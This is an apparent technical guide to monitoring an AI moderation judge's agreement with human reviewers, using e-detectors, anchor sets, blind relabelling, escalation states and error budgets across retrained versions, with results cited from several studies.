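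Predictions from a stronger model are worth adding when the team already runs one on some of the traffic and needs a narrow interval or frequent clearances. The auditor can get most of the available saving by still sampling verdicts with equal probability and changing only the calculation. If the stronger model stops working, the auditor can still analyze the same labels without its predictions.

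Unequal audit probabilities are more clearly useful for small groups. In the plan with six alarm tests, a language with 5% of the posts gets two labels a day, and its alarm takes 83 days to go off. If the auditor raises that language's audit probability from 0.4% to 2%, it gets ten labels a day and the alarm takes about 17 days. The other languages share the remaining 30 labels, and the standard error of the overall daily estimate rises from 4.7 to 5.2 points. The auditor can also change the audit probabilities over time, for example by labelling more verdicts as evidence against the judge grows, but must set each new probability before the draw it applies to.

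## Detecting a change after a long good record and finding its source

If a judge works well for months and then starts to fail, a test that uses the judge's whole record is slow to detect the change. Suppose the moderation judge agrees with people on 95% of the first 5,000 labels, or 125 days of auditing, and agreement then falls to 80%. The average since the start stays above 90% for another 2,500 labels, or two months. A confidence sequence for that average takes even longer to raise an alarm, because the whole interval has to lie below 90%.

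The alarm wealth recovers even more slowly. With λ = 1.11, the bet aimed at 80% agreement, the logarithm of the wealth falls by an average of 0.077 per label while agreement is 95%, so the wealth is about 10⁻¹⁶⁸ after 5,000 labels. If agreement then drops to 80%, the logarithm rises by an average of 0.044 per label, and the wealth needs about 8,700 labels, or more than seven months, to return to one. Plug-in bets avoid most of this loss, but the auditor starts betting only when the estimated agreement rate falls below 90%, which takes 2,500 labels after the drop.

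### Starting a new test at every label

The remedy is to start a new test at every label, so that one test begins just after the change and excludes the earlier record. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe the simplest version, in which the auditor raises an alarm as soon as any test rejects its null hypothesis.

The auditor does not have to keep track of thousands of tests. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, give two ways to combine them into a single number *M*, which starts at zero. If *L*ₙ is the factor for the newest label, here 0.889 for an agreement or 2 for a disagreement, the two rules are

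CUSUM: *M*ₙ = *L*ₙ × max(*M*ₙ₋₁, 1)

Shiryaev–Roberts: *M*ₙ = *L*ₙ × (*M*ₙ₋₁ + 1).

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", tracks the highest wealth among all the tests started so far. Whenever that wealth drops below one, CUSUM switches to a new test that starts with one unit. The Shiryaev–Roberts rule adds up the wealth of all the tests and starts a new test with one unit at each label. Page published CUSUM in 1954, and Shiryaev and Roberts published the other rule in the 1960s. Both rules originally used likelihood ratios. Shin and colleagues extend them to any valid bet, so they also work for a severity-weighted loss.

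After a long run of agreements, the CUSUM statistic is 0.89 and the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is 8. Two disagreements in a row raise them to 4 and 38. The same disagreements would raise the original test's wealth from 10⁻¹⁶⁸ to 4 × 10⁻¹⁶⁸.

Both rules are e-detectors, meaning nonnegative statistics that satisfy the following bound. If the judge is still healthy, the statistic's expected value whenever the auditor stops is at most the expected number of labels seen by then. The Shiryaev–Roberts rule has this property because each label adds a test with one unit of wealth, and no test's wealth is expected to grow. CUSUM has it too, since the highest wealth of any one test is never more than the total across tests.

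This property limits how often false alarms occur. Let *T* be the number of labels until a false alarm when nothing has changed. The expected value of *T* is called the average run length. If the auditor raises an alarm when *M* reaches 10,000, then *M* is at least 10,000 at the alarm, and its expected value there is at most the expected value of *T*. The average run length is therefore at least 10,000 labels, or 250 days.

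After agreement falls to 80%, a test that starts with one unit needs about ln 10,000 / 0.0444 = 207 labels, or just over five days, to reach the threshold. The delay does not grow with the length of the good record. Shin and colleagues' upper bound on the worst average delay adds a term for the variability of the factors and is about 262 labels for this judge.

| Threshold | Average run length, at least | Chance of a false alarm in the first 30 days, at most | Approximate delay at 80% agreement |
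|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25 days | No useful bound | 156 labels |
| 10,000 | 250 days | 12% | 207 labels |
| 100,000 | 2,500 days | 1.2% | 259 labels |

Making false alarms ten times rarer costs only about 52 labels of delay, so the auditor can afford a high threshold.

For a judge at exactly 90%, the average run length of the Shiryaev–Roberts rule equals the expected value of *M* at the alarm. The last disagreement can at most double *M*, so the average lies between 10,000 and about 20,000 labels. The CUSUM statistic is never higher than the Shiryaev–Roberts one, so with the same threshold it raises fewer false alarms and detects changes no sooner. An auditor who knows how a healthy judge behaves can lower the CUSUM threshold to match the Shiryaev–Roberts average run length. If the threshold is set this way and both agreement rates are known exactly, CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case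 average delay. Shin and colleagues recommend Shiryaev–Roberts when the auditor doesn't know how a healthy judge behaves, for example because the healthy rate varies.

The average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the auditor can again cover smaller declines by splitting the weight equally between a bet aimed at 80% agreement and one aimed at 87%. An alarm then takes about 223 labels if agreement falls to 80% and about 2,150 if it falls to 87%.

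Shin and colleagues tried such a mixture on the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball results from 2010 to 2018. They looked for a rise in the average points difference from −1 or lower to above 1, with an average run length of at least 1,000 games. The method raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team. It required only that no game's points difference exceed 80.

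### Limiting the frequency of false alarms or the chance of any

The tests in earlier sections limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. An e-detector with a fixed threshold limits only how often false alarms occur, and it will normally raise one eventually even if the judge stays at exactly 90%. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) warns that the stronger guarantee does not automatically carry over to a sum or maximum of restarted tests. For example, if an auditor kept the familiar threshold of 20 and used the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, a judge at exactly 90% would cause a false alarm after 20 to 42 labels on average, or about once a day.

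A rule can also have a long average run length and still raise many early false alarms. One that raised an alarm at the first label half the time, and otherwise waited for 20,000 labels, would be useless despite an average run length of about 10,000. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proves that an e-detector cannot behave like this, because with threshold *b* the probability of a false alarm within the first *t* labels is at most *t*/*b*. The third column of the table uses this bound with *t* = 1,200.

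The auditor can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm by giving the tests smaller initial stakes that add up to at most one unit. The total is then an ordinary e-process, and a threshold of 20 keeps the risk at 5% for an audit of any length. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) suggests a stake proportional to 1/(*s*(1 + ln *s*)²) for the test that starts at label *s*. A test that starts after 5,000 labels gets about a millionth of a unit and takes about 373 labels to reach 20 at 80% agreement. One that starts after 50,000 labels takes about 434. The extra delay from the smaller stake grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of labels before the change.

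Limiting the average run length suits a judge that stays in service indefinitely, if the team can investigate an alarm with little effort and then resume monitoring. Such a team can tolerate a false alarm about every 250 days in order to detect a failure in five days instead of nine. The stricter limit is better when a single false alarm would do lasting damage, such as by ending a supplier's contract.

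Both versions test whether agreement has fallen below a fixed healthy level. Saha and Ramdas also address the case where the rates before and after the change are both unknown. Their method runs the restarted tests against every possible constant rate and raises an alarm only when it has strong evidence against every one. It could detect a fall from 97% to 92%, which a test of the 90% level is designed to ignore. The basic version of their method treats the labels as independent draws at one constant rate, so harmless variation between 92% and 97% could also trigger an alarm.

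### Drops confined to one group

Suppose one language makes up a quarter of the posts the moderation judge reviews, and agreement with human labels in that language falls from 95% to 75% while the other languages stay at 95%. Overall agreement falls to exactly 90%, which is still the healthy level. An alarm on overall agreement would therefore count as false, even though the judge now disagrees with the human label on one in four posts in that language.

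*Who Drifted* reports a similar failure. Li monitored scores for chatbot answers and lowered quality on one criterion, helpfulness, for creative-writing prompts only. A monitor that pooled all topics missed the milder of two declines in every run, whether it sampled 10%, 20% or 30% of the items. Separate monitors for each topic also missed nearly all of these declines at the 10% rate, but they caught half at 20% and nearly three quarters at 30%, even with a stricter threshold to correct for the number of tests.

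An auditor who sets a minimum average run length needs less correction than this. Ramdas shows that an e-detector can count only the labels it uses. If three Shiryaev–Roberts detectors each take the labels for one language, their sum is therefore an e-detector for the whole stream. The auditor can use a threshold of 10,000 for each language and still keep an average run length of at least 10,000 labels overall. Adding a fourth detector for overall agreement counts every label twice, so the thresholds rise to 20,000. If agreement in one language falls to 75% and that language gets ten labels a day, an alarm takes about 117 labels, or 12 days. The overall detector needs about 16 more labels than before to detect a general fall to 80%.

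### Three possible sources

An alarm shows that the judge and the reviewers now disagree more often. The judge, the traffic, or the reviewers' standard may have changed, and the right response depends on the source. To help find it, the current judge can rescore old items and current reviewers can relabel them.

| What changed | Agreement on new posts | Judge's verdicts on old items | Reviewers' labels on old items |
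|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Falls | Change | Stay the same |
| Traffic | Falls | Stay the same | Stay the same |
| Human standards | Falls | Stay the same | Change |

More than one source can be active at once, and both judges and reviewers vary a little even when nothing has changed.

The table identifies changed traffic only by elimination, but the auditor can test for it directly. Suppose the judge agrees with reviewers on 99% of clear posts and 59% of ambiguous ones. If 10% of posts are ambiguous, overall agreement is 95%. If that share rises to 47.5%, agreement falls to 80% with no change in the judge or the reviewers. The auditor can weight the new labels so that ambiguous posts count for 10% again. If the weighted agreement is close to 95%, the new mix of posts explains the decline. If it is still close to 80%, agreement has fallen within the two types of post.

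This calculation requires someone to sort the posts into types. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) does a similar job without predefined types by training two classifiers to tell recent items from older ones. The first sees only the items, and the second also sees their labels. If the first succeeds, the traffic has changed. If the second does better than the first, the relationship between items and labels has changed. When old and new items hardly overlap, the method reports them as "incomparable", because nobody can tell whether the old relationship still holds for items that no longer appear.

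In 40 simulated streams, ten of which had no change, Oda's method raised no false alarms and identified the type of every change. Identifying each change took 500 to 1,650 items, which would be 12 to 41 days of human labels in the moderation example. On the streams where only the traffic had changed, automatic retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%.

In an audit, the label would be whether the judge and the human agree. If the relationship between posts and agreement changes, either the judge or the human could be the source, so the auditor still needs the checks on old items.

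### Li's anchor set

An anchor set is a fixed set of human-labelled items that the current judge scores repeatedly. New traffic cannot affect these scores because the items and their labels stay the same, so if the scores shift, the judge has changed.

Li developed the method for teams that use a strong judge to monitor a product such as a chatbot. When the scores fall, the team needs to know whether the product has become worse or the judge has become stricter. A moderation team has the same problem when disagreement rises. The method has four steps:

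1. Before monitoring starts, set aside the anchors and record the original judge's scores for them.
2. At regular intervals, draw one anchor at random and have the current judge score it. With all scores between 0 and 1, calculate the gap statistic *g* = (judge's score − human label + 1)/2.
3. Compare *g* with its original average *q*, using two bets. One multiplies its wealth by 1 + λ(*q* − *g*) and grows if the judge becomes stricter. The other multiplies its wealth by 1 + λ(*g* − *q*) and grows if the judge becomes more lenient.
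4. Raise an anchor alarm when any wealth reaches the threshold, which allows for both directions and every scoring criterion.

If the human label is 0.75 and the judge's score is 0.5, *g* is 0.375. A perfect match gives 0.5. The wealth in step 3 is a separate e-process from the one that monitors the product. With five criteria, two directions and an error budget of 10%, its threshold is (5 × 2)/0.1 = 100.

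The baseline *q* is the original judge's average over the entire anchor set, so it has no sampling error, unlike an agreement rate estimated at launch. It is exact only if an unchanged judge always gives the same item the same score. If scores vary, the auditor should average several of the original judge's scores for each anchor.

A guard window of *W* items then determines the verdict. The verdict is "judge" if the anchor alarm comes before the product alarm or at most *W* items after it. If the product alarm sounds and no anchor alarm follows within *W* items, the verdict is "system", meaning the product. With *W* = 300 and a product alarm at item 600, the team waits until item 900 before blaming the product. When both have changed, the rule is designed to return "judge", because a changed judge makes the product alarm unreliable.

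If the judge has not changed, the chance that the team ever blames it is at most the anchor error budget, however wide the window is. The team can also make the opposite mistake and blame the product when the judge has changed. A stricter judge lowers the product's scores, and the team blames the product if the alarm on those scores sounds more than *W* items before the anchor alarm.

### How well the attribution worked

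Li tested the method on the two datasets from the comparison with the z-test, again with 1,200 items, a change at item 300 and 60 runs per condition. The main set-up used 200 anchors and scored one after every fifth item.

The silent version change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. The anchors detected it in 60 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 50 of 60 on TL;DR, and no run attributed the change to the product. Two of the HelpSteer2 alarms probably came before the change, which would explain why the earlier comparison of detectors gave 97% rather than 100%. The lack of wrong attributions is weak evidence, because the product monitor tested only for falling scores and a lenient judge raises them.

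A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it lowered the scores and could set off the product alarm. Li ran 60 streams in which only the judge changed and 60 in which the product also became worse. On HelpSteer2, the product was wrongly blamed in 29 of these 120 streams with a window of 50 items, 18 with a window of 150 and 10 with a window of 300. On TL;DR, it was wrongly blamed in 5, 1 and 0. The stricter prompt lowered the TL;DR scores more, so the anchor alarm came sooner.

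The method failed when Li used only 50 anchors and scored one after every twentieth item. The next table gives the results for an artificial drop of 0.25 in the judge's scores, with a window of 50 items. It again combines runs with and without a decline in the product.

| Anchors | Dataset | Verdict "judge", out of 120 | Verdict "system", out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200, one every 5 items | HelpSteer2 | 120 | 0 |
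| 200, one every 5 items | TL;DR | 114 | 6 |
| 50, one every 20 items | HelpSteer2 | 22 | 98 |
| 50, one every 20 items | TL;DR | 8 | 112 |

With the smaller set-up, the anchor alarm took a median of 420 to 440 items, and the product alarm usually came first. The slower scoring probably caused most of the delay, because it determines how much evidence arrives, while the number of anchors determines how well they represent the judge's work. The smaller set-up also detected the silent version change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

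A moderation team can avoid this shortage because scoring an anchor again requires no new human label. Scoring 200 randomly drawn anchors a day would add 2% to the judge's workload and give five times as many observations as the human audit. If the judge's agreement with the anchor labels fell from 95% to 80%, a CUSUM detector with a threshold of 10,000 would detect the drop after about 66 anchor scores, a third of a day's supply.

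The team should use an e-detector for the anchors as well. In Li's experiments, the change came after only 60 anchor scores, so the results do not show how a single e-process would perform after a long good record. The anchors were also pooled across topics, which makes it harder to detect a change that affects only one topic, such as code.

### Changes that an average gap can hide

The average gap can stay the same while a judge gets worse. Suppose a moderation judge wrongly removes 5% of the anchor posts and misses violations in another 5%. If both figures rise to 10%, the extra errors cancel in the average, but agreement falls from 90% to 80%. The auditor should also monitor agreement on the anchors, and preferably each kind of error separately. Half of the anchor set can be violations, to make up for the random sample containing only two a day.

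Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of three open-weight judges on research proposals and found a more extreme case. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it still wrote a specific justification for each. It was also more lenient on average, but adjusting for that would not have restored the lost distinctions. The newer Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, both on the anchors and on a larger pool of proposals. The newer Gemma model was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but only 0.11 on the pool, where the difference could have been due to chance. Anchors can therefore show that a judge has changed but overstate how much its everyday scores have shifted.

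Zhang and Yang propose collecting about 200 anchor scores for each new version. The auditor first checks whether the scores have collapsed onto a few values, then whether the items have changed order by more than the judge's normal variation, and only then whether the average score has changed.

Fewer anchors can be enough when both versions of a judge score the same ones. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared five pairs of model versions that graded Brazilian school essays out of 1,000 points. Every version change made the grading harsher or more lenient, by up to 133 points. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions detected four of the five changes, and detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays. This comparison works when a team knows about the change and can score every anchor with both versions, but detecting a silent change requires continuous monitoring.

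A new version is not necessarily a better judge either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared Qwen3 judges of increasing size and found only one robust improvement between neighbouring models. They found none between successive MiniMax releases.

### Stale anchors and changing human standards

Anchors become stale when their labels no longer reflect the current standard. If reviewers gradually start removing insults they used to allow, an unchanged judge will still match the old anchor labels while it disagrees with more and more of the reviewers' new labels. The anchors correctly show that the judge has not changed. If engineers then update the judge to follow the new standard, the anchors will trigger an alarm even though the judge has improved. Li recommends relabelling the anchors periodically. The auditor should also add recent posts,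 because a judge could change on a kind of post that the old anchors do not contain.

If the written policy changes, the auditor knows when to relabel. Gradual changes in how reviewers apply the same policy are harder to see, so the auditor checks for them by blind relabelling. The auditor mixes old posts with new ones, hides the earlier labels and does not tell the reviewers which posts are repeats, because reviewers who knew might try to reproduce the original decision.

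Educational testing has long used this method. In the US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), current scorers re-score answers from earlier years. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) expects agreement across years to be about the same as agreement between scorers in the earlier year. The moderation team already has a similar baseline because it sends a small random share of posts to a second reviewer.

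The direction of the changes matters as much as their number. Suppose current reviewers relabel 400 old posts drawn at random, and 32 labels change. The old and new labels agree on 92% of the posts, which may be no lower than the usual agreement between two reviewers. But if 24 posts changed from "allow" to "remove" and only 8 changed the other way, reviewers have probably become stricter. With no drift, each direction would be equally likely, and McNemar's test, which ignores the labels that stayed the same, gives a 0.7% chance of a split at least this uneven.

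The auditor can also run the check continuously by betting on the direction of each change. Suppose the auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and always stakes half the current wealth on "stricter". Each change toward stricter then multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and each change toward more lenient halves it. After 24 changes toward stricter and 8 toward more lenient, the wealth is 66. If the auditor instead splits the initial wealth equally between this bet and a matching one on "more lenient", the total is 33, still above the threshold of 20.

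The old posts should be a random sample that ignores their original labels. Suppose an auditor instead chose half the repeats from posts that reviewers removed, because only 5% of posts are violations. Some of those removals would be mistakes, and many of these would change to "allow" on a second review even if the standard had stayed the same. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, criticise a related error in educational testing, where analysts commonly use methods that assume the wrong sampling model for rescored papers.

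Small relabelling studies leave much uncertainty about whether an annotator's standards have shifted. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) hid 80 repeats among the sentences that each of two annotators labelled. The first annotator kept 61 of the original labels and the second kept 67. The first changed three labels to "annoying", the main category, and four from "annoying" to something else. The second changed two to "annoying" and none from it. McNemar's test detected no drift for either annotator. Yet on one group of items, the second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days. That annotator's two changes involving "annoying" were too few to confirm or rule out a shift in standards.

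Individual reviewers can also change much faster than a written standard. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined 2,571 people who had each labelled 200 images in one session. Their average accuracy was 94.9%, but some people's accuracy changed considerably within the session. One person was nearly perfect for most of it, then declined and partly recovered. The auditor should therefore spread the repeated posts across reviewers and times of day, and record who labelled each one. If most of the changed labels come from one reviewer, the auditor can have others label the same posts before concluding that the team's standard has changed.

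## What an alarm sets off: escalation, retraining and return to service

An alarm shows that the judge and people disagree too often, but the team still has to decide how to respond. It can do this in advance by defining four possible states for the judge in the written plan, along with the test results that move it from one state to another.

| State | Who decides about posts | Audit labels a day | What ends the state |
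|---|---|---|---|
| On trial | Humans, while the judge gives verdicts in the background | 40 | Clearance wealth reaches 20 (cleared) or alarm wealth reaches 20 (suspended) |
| Cleared | The judge | 40 | Alarm wealth reaches 5 (closer watch) |
| Under closer watch | The judge | 200 | Alarm wealth reaches 20 (suspended) or falls to 1 (cleared) |
| Suspended | Humans | One fixed sample after the alarm | Engineers have found the cause and dealt with it (on trial) |

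If a judge between the two levels passes its trial and later sets off an alarm, the plan might let it keep deciding on posts during the repair, provided a new clearance test on labels drawn since the alarm again shows agreement above 80%.

### Matching the response to the evidence

Ville's inequality implies that a healthy judge's alarm wealth has at most a 1/*c* chance of ever reaching a level *c*. If closer monitoring starts at a level of 5 and suspension at 20, a healthy judge has at most a 20% chance of ever being monitored more closely and at most a 5% chance of ever being suspended. Responses that are more disruptive when unnecessary should have higher levels.

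Closer watch adds little work. For a judge at exactly 90%, the wealth typically takes about 44 labels to fall from 5 back to 1, which is less than a quarter of a day at 200 labels a day. From there the chance of reaching 5 again is at most 20%, so the chance that a healthy judge comes under closer watch twice is at most 4%.

Suspending the judge requires 10,000 human labels a day, or 30,000 if the diagnosis takes three days. With an alarm level of 20, the expected number of labels used on a needless suspension is at most 5% of those 30,000, or 1,500. With a level of 5, it could be as high as 6,000.

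The extra labels save the most time when the decline is small. If agreement has fallen to 80%, the wealth takes about 31 labels to climb from 5 to 20, and faster labeling shortens the climb from 19 hours to four. If agreement has fallen to 87% and the auditor uses the smaller bet aimed at that rate, the climb takes about 300 labels, and faster labeling shortens it from seven and a half days to one and a half.

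No level of wealth justifies retraining on its own. Retraining should wait until the checks on old items have pointed to a source.

For a judge with a long good record, the auditor can apply the same levels to the total wealth of restarted tests whose stakes total at most one unit. If the auditor uses an e-detector instead, the levels limit how often a healthy judge triggers each response. With levels of 1,000 for closer watch and 10,000 for suspension, the auditor puts a healthy judge under closer watch at most once every 25 days on average and suspends it at most once every 250.

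### Raising the audit probability with the wealth

The jump from 40 to 200 labels could also be gradual. In *Who Drifted*, Li sets the probability π of checking the next item by the rule

π = π₀ + (1 − π₀) × min(*W*/*b*, 1),

where π₀ is the lowest permitted probability, *W* is the wealth before that item and *b* is the alarm threshold. The rate starts near π₀ and approaches 100% as the evidence nears an alarm.

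The false alarm guarantee survives because π depends only on past wealth, so the auditor sets it before the draw it applies to.

Li tested the rule on the declines in helpfulness for creative-writing prompts, with a separate monitor for each topic. A cheap model scored every answer and an expensive one scored a sample of them. The table shows the results for the milder decline, with cost relative to having the expensive model score every answer.

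| Sampling rule | Cost | Declines missed | Median delay in items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising with wealth, from 10% | 0.28 | 53% | 706 |
| Fixed at 20% | 0.33 | 50% | about 660 |
| Fixed at 30% | 0.43 | 28% | about 585 |
| Every item | 1.00 | 2% | 327 |

The evidence-triggered sampling rule saved some money but did not detect more declines. It missed about as many mild declines as a fixed rate of 20%, and its alarms came later. It missed 22% of the more severe declines, compared with 12% at the fixed rate. Most of the saving comes from quiet periods, when the rule cost 0.24 and the fixed rate 0.33. Evidence-triggered sampling cannot make up for a starting rate that is too low. When the rule started from 2% instead of 10%, it missed 95% of the mild declines, because so few items had scores that the wealth hardly grew.

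The moderation team could not use Li's formula unchanged. Li's threshold was 300, so a starting wealth of 1 added only about a third of a percentage point to π. With a threshold of 20 it would add five points, and the team would need about 540 human labels on the first day. Capping the rate at 2% solves this:

π = 0.4% + 1.6% × min(*W*/20, 1).

The auditor then draws about 48 labels a day at a wealth of 1, 80 at a wealth of 5 and 120 at a wealth of 10. If π changes only once a day, each day's labels are an equal-probability sample of that day's traffic, so the alarm test can use them without weights.

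### Comparing the responses

Once the wealth reaches 20, the team can hand the judging to people, go back to an earlier version of the judge, change its prompt or retrain it.

| Response | When it takes effect | Main cost | Harm if the judge was sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | As soon as reviewers are available | 10,000 labels a day | Wasted time and slower decisions |
| Return to an earlier version | After a trial | Little beyond the trial | Loss of whatever the newer version did better |
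| Changed prompt | After rewriting and a trial | Little beyond the trial | An untried judge replaces a sound one |
| Retraining | After days or weeks of work and a trial | New training labels, computing and the trial | The same, at greater expense |

Human review should come first because it works whatever the cause. The other three responses help only if they fit the diagnosis. Restoring an earlier version of the judge helps if the newer one caused the decline, but the earlier version will probably fail too if the traffic or the reviewers' standard has changed.

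Repairing a judge by changing its prompt can produce a very different judge, even when the change looks small. Li's stricter prompt instructed the same model to choose the lower score when undecided between two. With that prompt, the model gave the same helpfulness score as before to only 45% of chatbot answers, and the same overall score to only 26% of summaries.

Replacing the model can fail as well. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, Dubey and Huo (2026) monitored a question-answering service that returns a set of possible answers and records a miss when the correct one is not among them. The questions shifted from biology and history to philosophy, and in most runs the rising wealth triggered a switch to a larger model. The miss rate was 20.7% before the switch and 21.0% after, above the permitted 17.5% both times. The switch did not help because the larger model had been calibrated on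 biology and history rather than philosophy.

In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) tested a graded procedure of this kind on image streams. Their system computes an upper bound on the current error rate from a few randomly sampled labels. If the bound exceeds 20%, the system hands cases to people and then schedules a return to an earlier version or, failing that, retraining. Minimum waiting times keep it from repeating either step too often. The next table gives the results for a stream of tissue images from different hospitals.

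| Policy | Total cost | Steps with error above 20% | Steps until recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm without a response | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |
| Retraining on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 96 |
| Chosen responses, without the bound | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
| Chosen responses, with the bound | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |

The graded procedure was safer and cost less than scheduled retraining, both here and on two other streams. However, the costs are assumed, with one retraining counted as 240 labels. The error rate also leaves out cases that the system hands to people, so handing over difficult cases lowers it by definition.

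The moderation team should not copy the rule for handing over work, which suspends a model at any step where the labels fail to prove that its error rate is below 20%. With the published formula, proving this for a judge at 90% agreement would take about 880 labels from current traffic, or 22 days of auditing. The four states instead require proof of adequate agreement only once, at the trial, and proof of a decline afterwards.

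### Measuring the drop after an alarm

The agreement rate at the moment of an alarm is a poor estimate of the judge's true agreement rate. With λ = 1.11, the alarm comes as soon as the number of disagreements reaches about 3.7 + 0.145*n*, where *n* is the number of labels. The observed rate is therefore always 65% for an alarm at label 20, 75% at label 40 and 83.5% at label 200, whether the true rate is 70% or 87%. For a judge whose true rate is 80%, the rate at the alarm averages about 75.5%.

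*Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that stopping when an average crosses a preset upper boundary biases the average upwards. An alarm goes off when the agreement rate crosses a lower boundary, so the rate measured at that point is biased downwards.

*On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) shows that when a test has a deadline, the bias has opposite signs in runs that cross the alarm threshold and runs that end before reaching it. Suppose the auditor starts a new alarm test on a judge whose true agreement with human labels is exactly 80%, and stops after at most 40 labels. About 35% of such tests raise an alarm, and observed agreement in them averages 67%. In the rest it averages 83.5%. The overall average is about 78%, still below the true rate.

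A team that ignores this bias can easily credit a repair with an improvement that never happened. If agreement was 67% at the alarm and 80% in the next week's labels, the new prompt seems to have added 13 points. But a judge whose true agreement rate was 80% throughout would often produce the same figures.

One solution is to estimate the bias and subtract it. *Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules* (2019) credits Whitehead with a 1986 formula for the bias after a sequential probability ratio test, and lists several corrected estimates. Collecting fresh labels is simpler. After the alarm, the auditor fixes a new sample size, draws the items at random and leaves out all earlier labels. An ordinary confidence interval is then valid because the auditor looks only once. With 400 labels and 80% agreement, the interval extends about four percentage points to either side.

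These labels take little extra work to collect during a suspension because people are already reviewing every post. The judge only has to keep running in the background, with its verdicts hidden from the reviewers.

### The trial of a retrained judge

A retrained judge needs its own clearance test, because its predecessor's clearance does not apply to it. The test needs labels that nobody used to train the judge, tune its prompt or choose it from among several candidates, because a model can match the labels it learned from without matching people's labels on new posts.

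Choosing among candidates causes a similar error even if none of them trained on the labels. Dubey and Huo simulated equally good candidates, picked the one that looked best on a set of labels and then used the same labels to set its threshold. The target miss rate was 10%, but the actual rate was 12.5% with five candidates and 15.9% with 100. When they set the threshold on fresh labels instead, the rate stayed at the target.

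The safe order is therefore to choose the version, draw fresh labels, run the clearance test and only then put the judge into service. The team can compare any number of candidates before the test without correcting for how many it compared, because the fresh labels played no part in the choice. If the team runs the clearance test on several candidates, each test needs its own share of the error budget, including tests of versions it later discards.

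Settings made for the old judge also need to be redone. In another test, Dubey and Huo replaced a model with a smaller one. The miss rate stayed at 8.9% with a threshold calibrated for the smaller model, but rose to 15.4% with the larger model's threshold. A moderation judge that removes posts above a certain confidence score could fail in the same way.

During a suspension, people can produce enough labels for a clearance test within minutes. The auditor should still sample posts at random over a few days, because posts on a Monday morning may differ from those on a Saturday night.

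### How errors add up over versions

If each trial has a 5% risk of falsely clearing a failing judge, the risk over many trials can be large. For 20 failing versions with independent trials, the chance of at least one false clearance is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

A team that retrains until something passes can run into exactly this problem.

The auditor can instead limit the total error by dividing one budget among all the trials. If the budget is 5% and the team will hold at most 20 trials, each can have 0.25%. Clearance then requires a wealth of 400, which takes about 163 labels at 90% agreement. If there is no limit on the number of versions, version *k* can have a share of 6/(π²*k*²), since these shares add up to one. The table applies this schedule to a total of 5%.

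| Version | Error budget | Wealth required | Labels until clearance | Days at 40 labels a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 33 | 95 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.76% | 132 | 133 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 0.12% | 822 | 183 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 0.030% | 3,290 | 221 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 0.0076% | 13,160 | 259 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 0.00030% | 329,000 | 346 | 8.7 |

With the full 5%, each version would need about 82 labels. The tenth needs 221 instead, and even the hundredth needs only 346.

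*Certified Adaptive Refresh* applies the same accounting to a monitor whose permitted miss rate changes with each version. Fresh labelled questions for each new version yield an "allowance", an upper bound on its miss rate that has a small chance of being wrong. A single betting process tests whether misses exceed the current allowance, and its wealth carries over between versions instead of being reset to 1. Dubey and Huo prove that the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the error budget for the bets plus the total error budget for the allowances, however many times the monitor is replaced and whatever prompts each replacement.

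Their simulations show how the guarantee fails when an operator breaks the rules. With 100 replacements and a 5% risk for each allowance, at least one false alarm or wrong allowance occurred in 99% of runs. Dividing the 5% equally among the replacements reduced this to 4.9%. A monitor that set the allowance after seeing each outcome raised false alarms in 15% of runs, above the 5% limit. With six rules that set it beforehand, the rate stayed between 2.3% and 2.9%.

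The moderation judge is simpler because its healthy level is fixed at 90% rather than estimated for each version. The auditor can carry the alarm wealth over after a routine update, but not after an alarm, because the wealth is then already at 20 or more and would suspend the new version at once. After an alarm, the auditor has to start another alarm test with its own share of the alarm budget. Under the schedule in the table, the tenth such test needs a wealth of 3,290, which takes about 182 labels at 80% agreement instead of 67.

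### The case for a separate guarantee for each version

If the budget shrinks with each version, the tenth version must meet a stricter standard than the first, even though only the version in service affects users. A false clearance also does limited harm if the alarm test keeps running, because a judge at 80% will probably be suspended within days. On this view, each version should get its own 5% test.

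Medical statisticians disagree about a similar question in platform trials, where investigators add new treatments over time. *Statistical consideration when adding new arms to ongoing clinical trials* considers it legitimate to give each new comparison the same error rate as the first if the comparisons count as independent investigations. *Online control of the False Discovery Rate in group-sequential platform trials* reports that there is no consensus and describes a compromise that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all findings. Robertson, Wason and colleagues (2023), in *Online error rate control for platform trials*, propose methods for deciding about each treatment as it arrives, without knowing how many will follow.

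Limiting the risk of clearing each failing version to 5% does not limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of cleared judges that are failing, to 5%. Suppose that 90 of 100 retrained versions are failing and ten are healthy. About 4.5 failing versions pass, along with all ten healthy ones, so about 31% of the cleared judges are failing. This share rises when retraining produces a higher proportion of failing versions.

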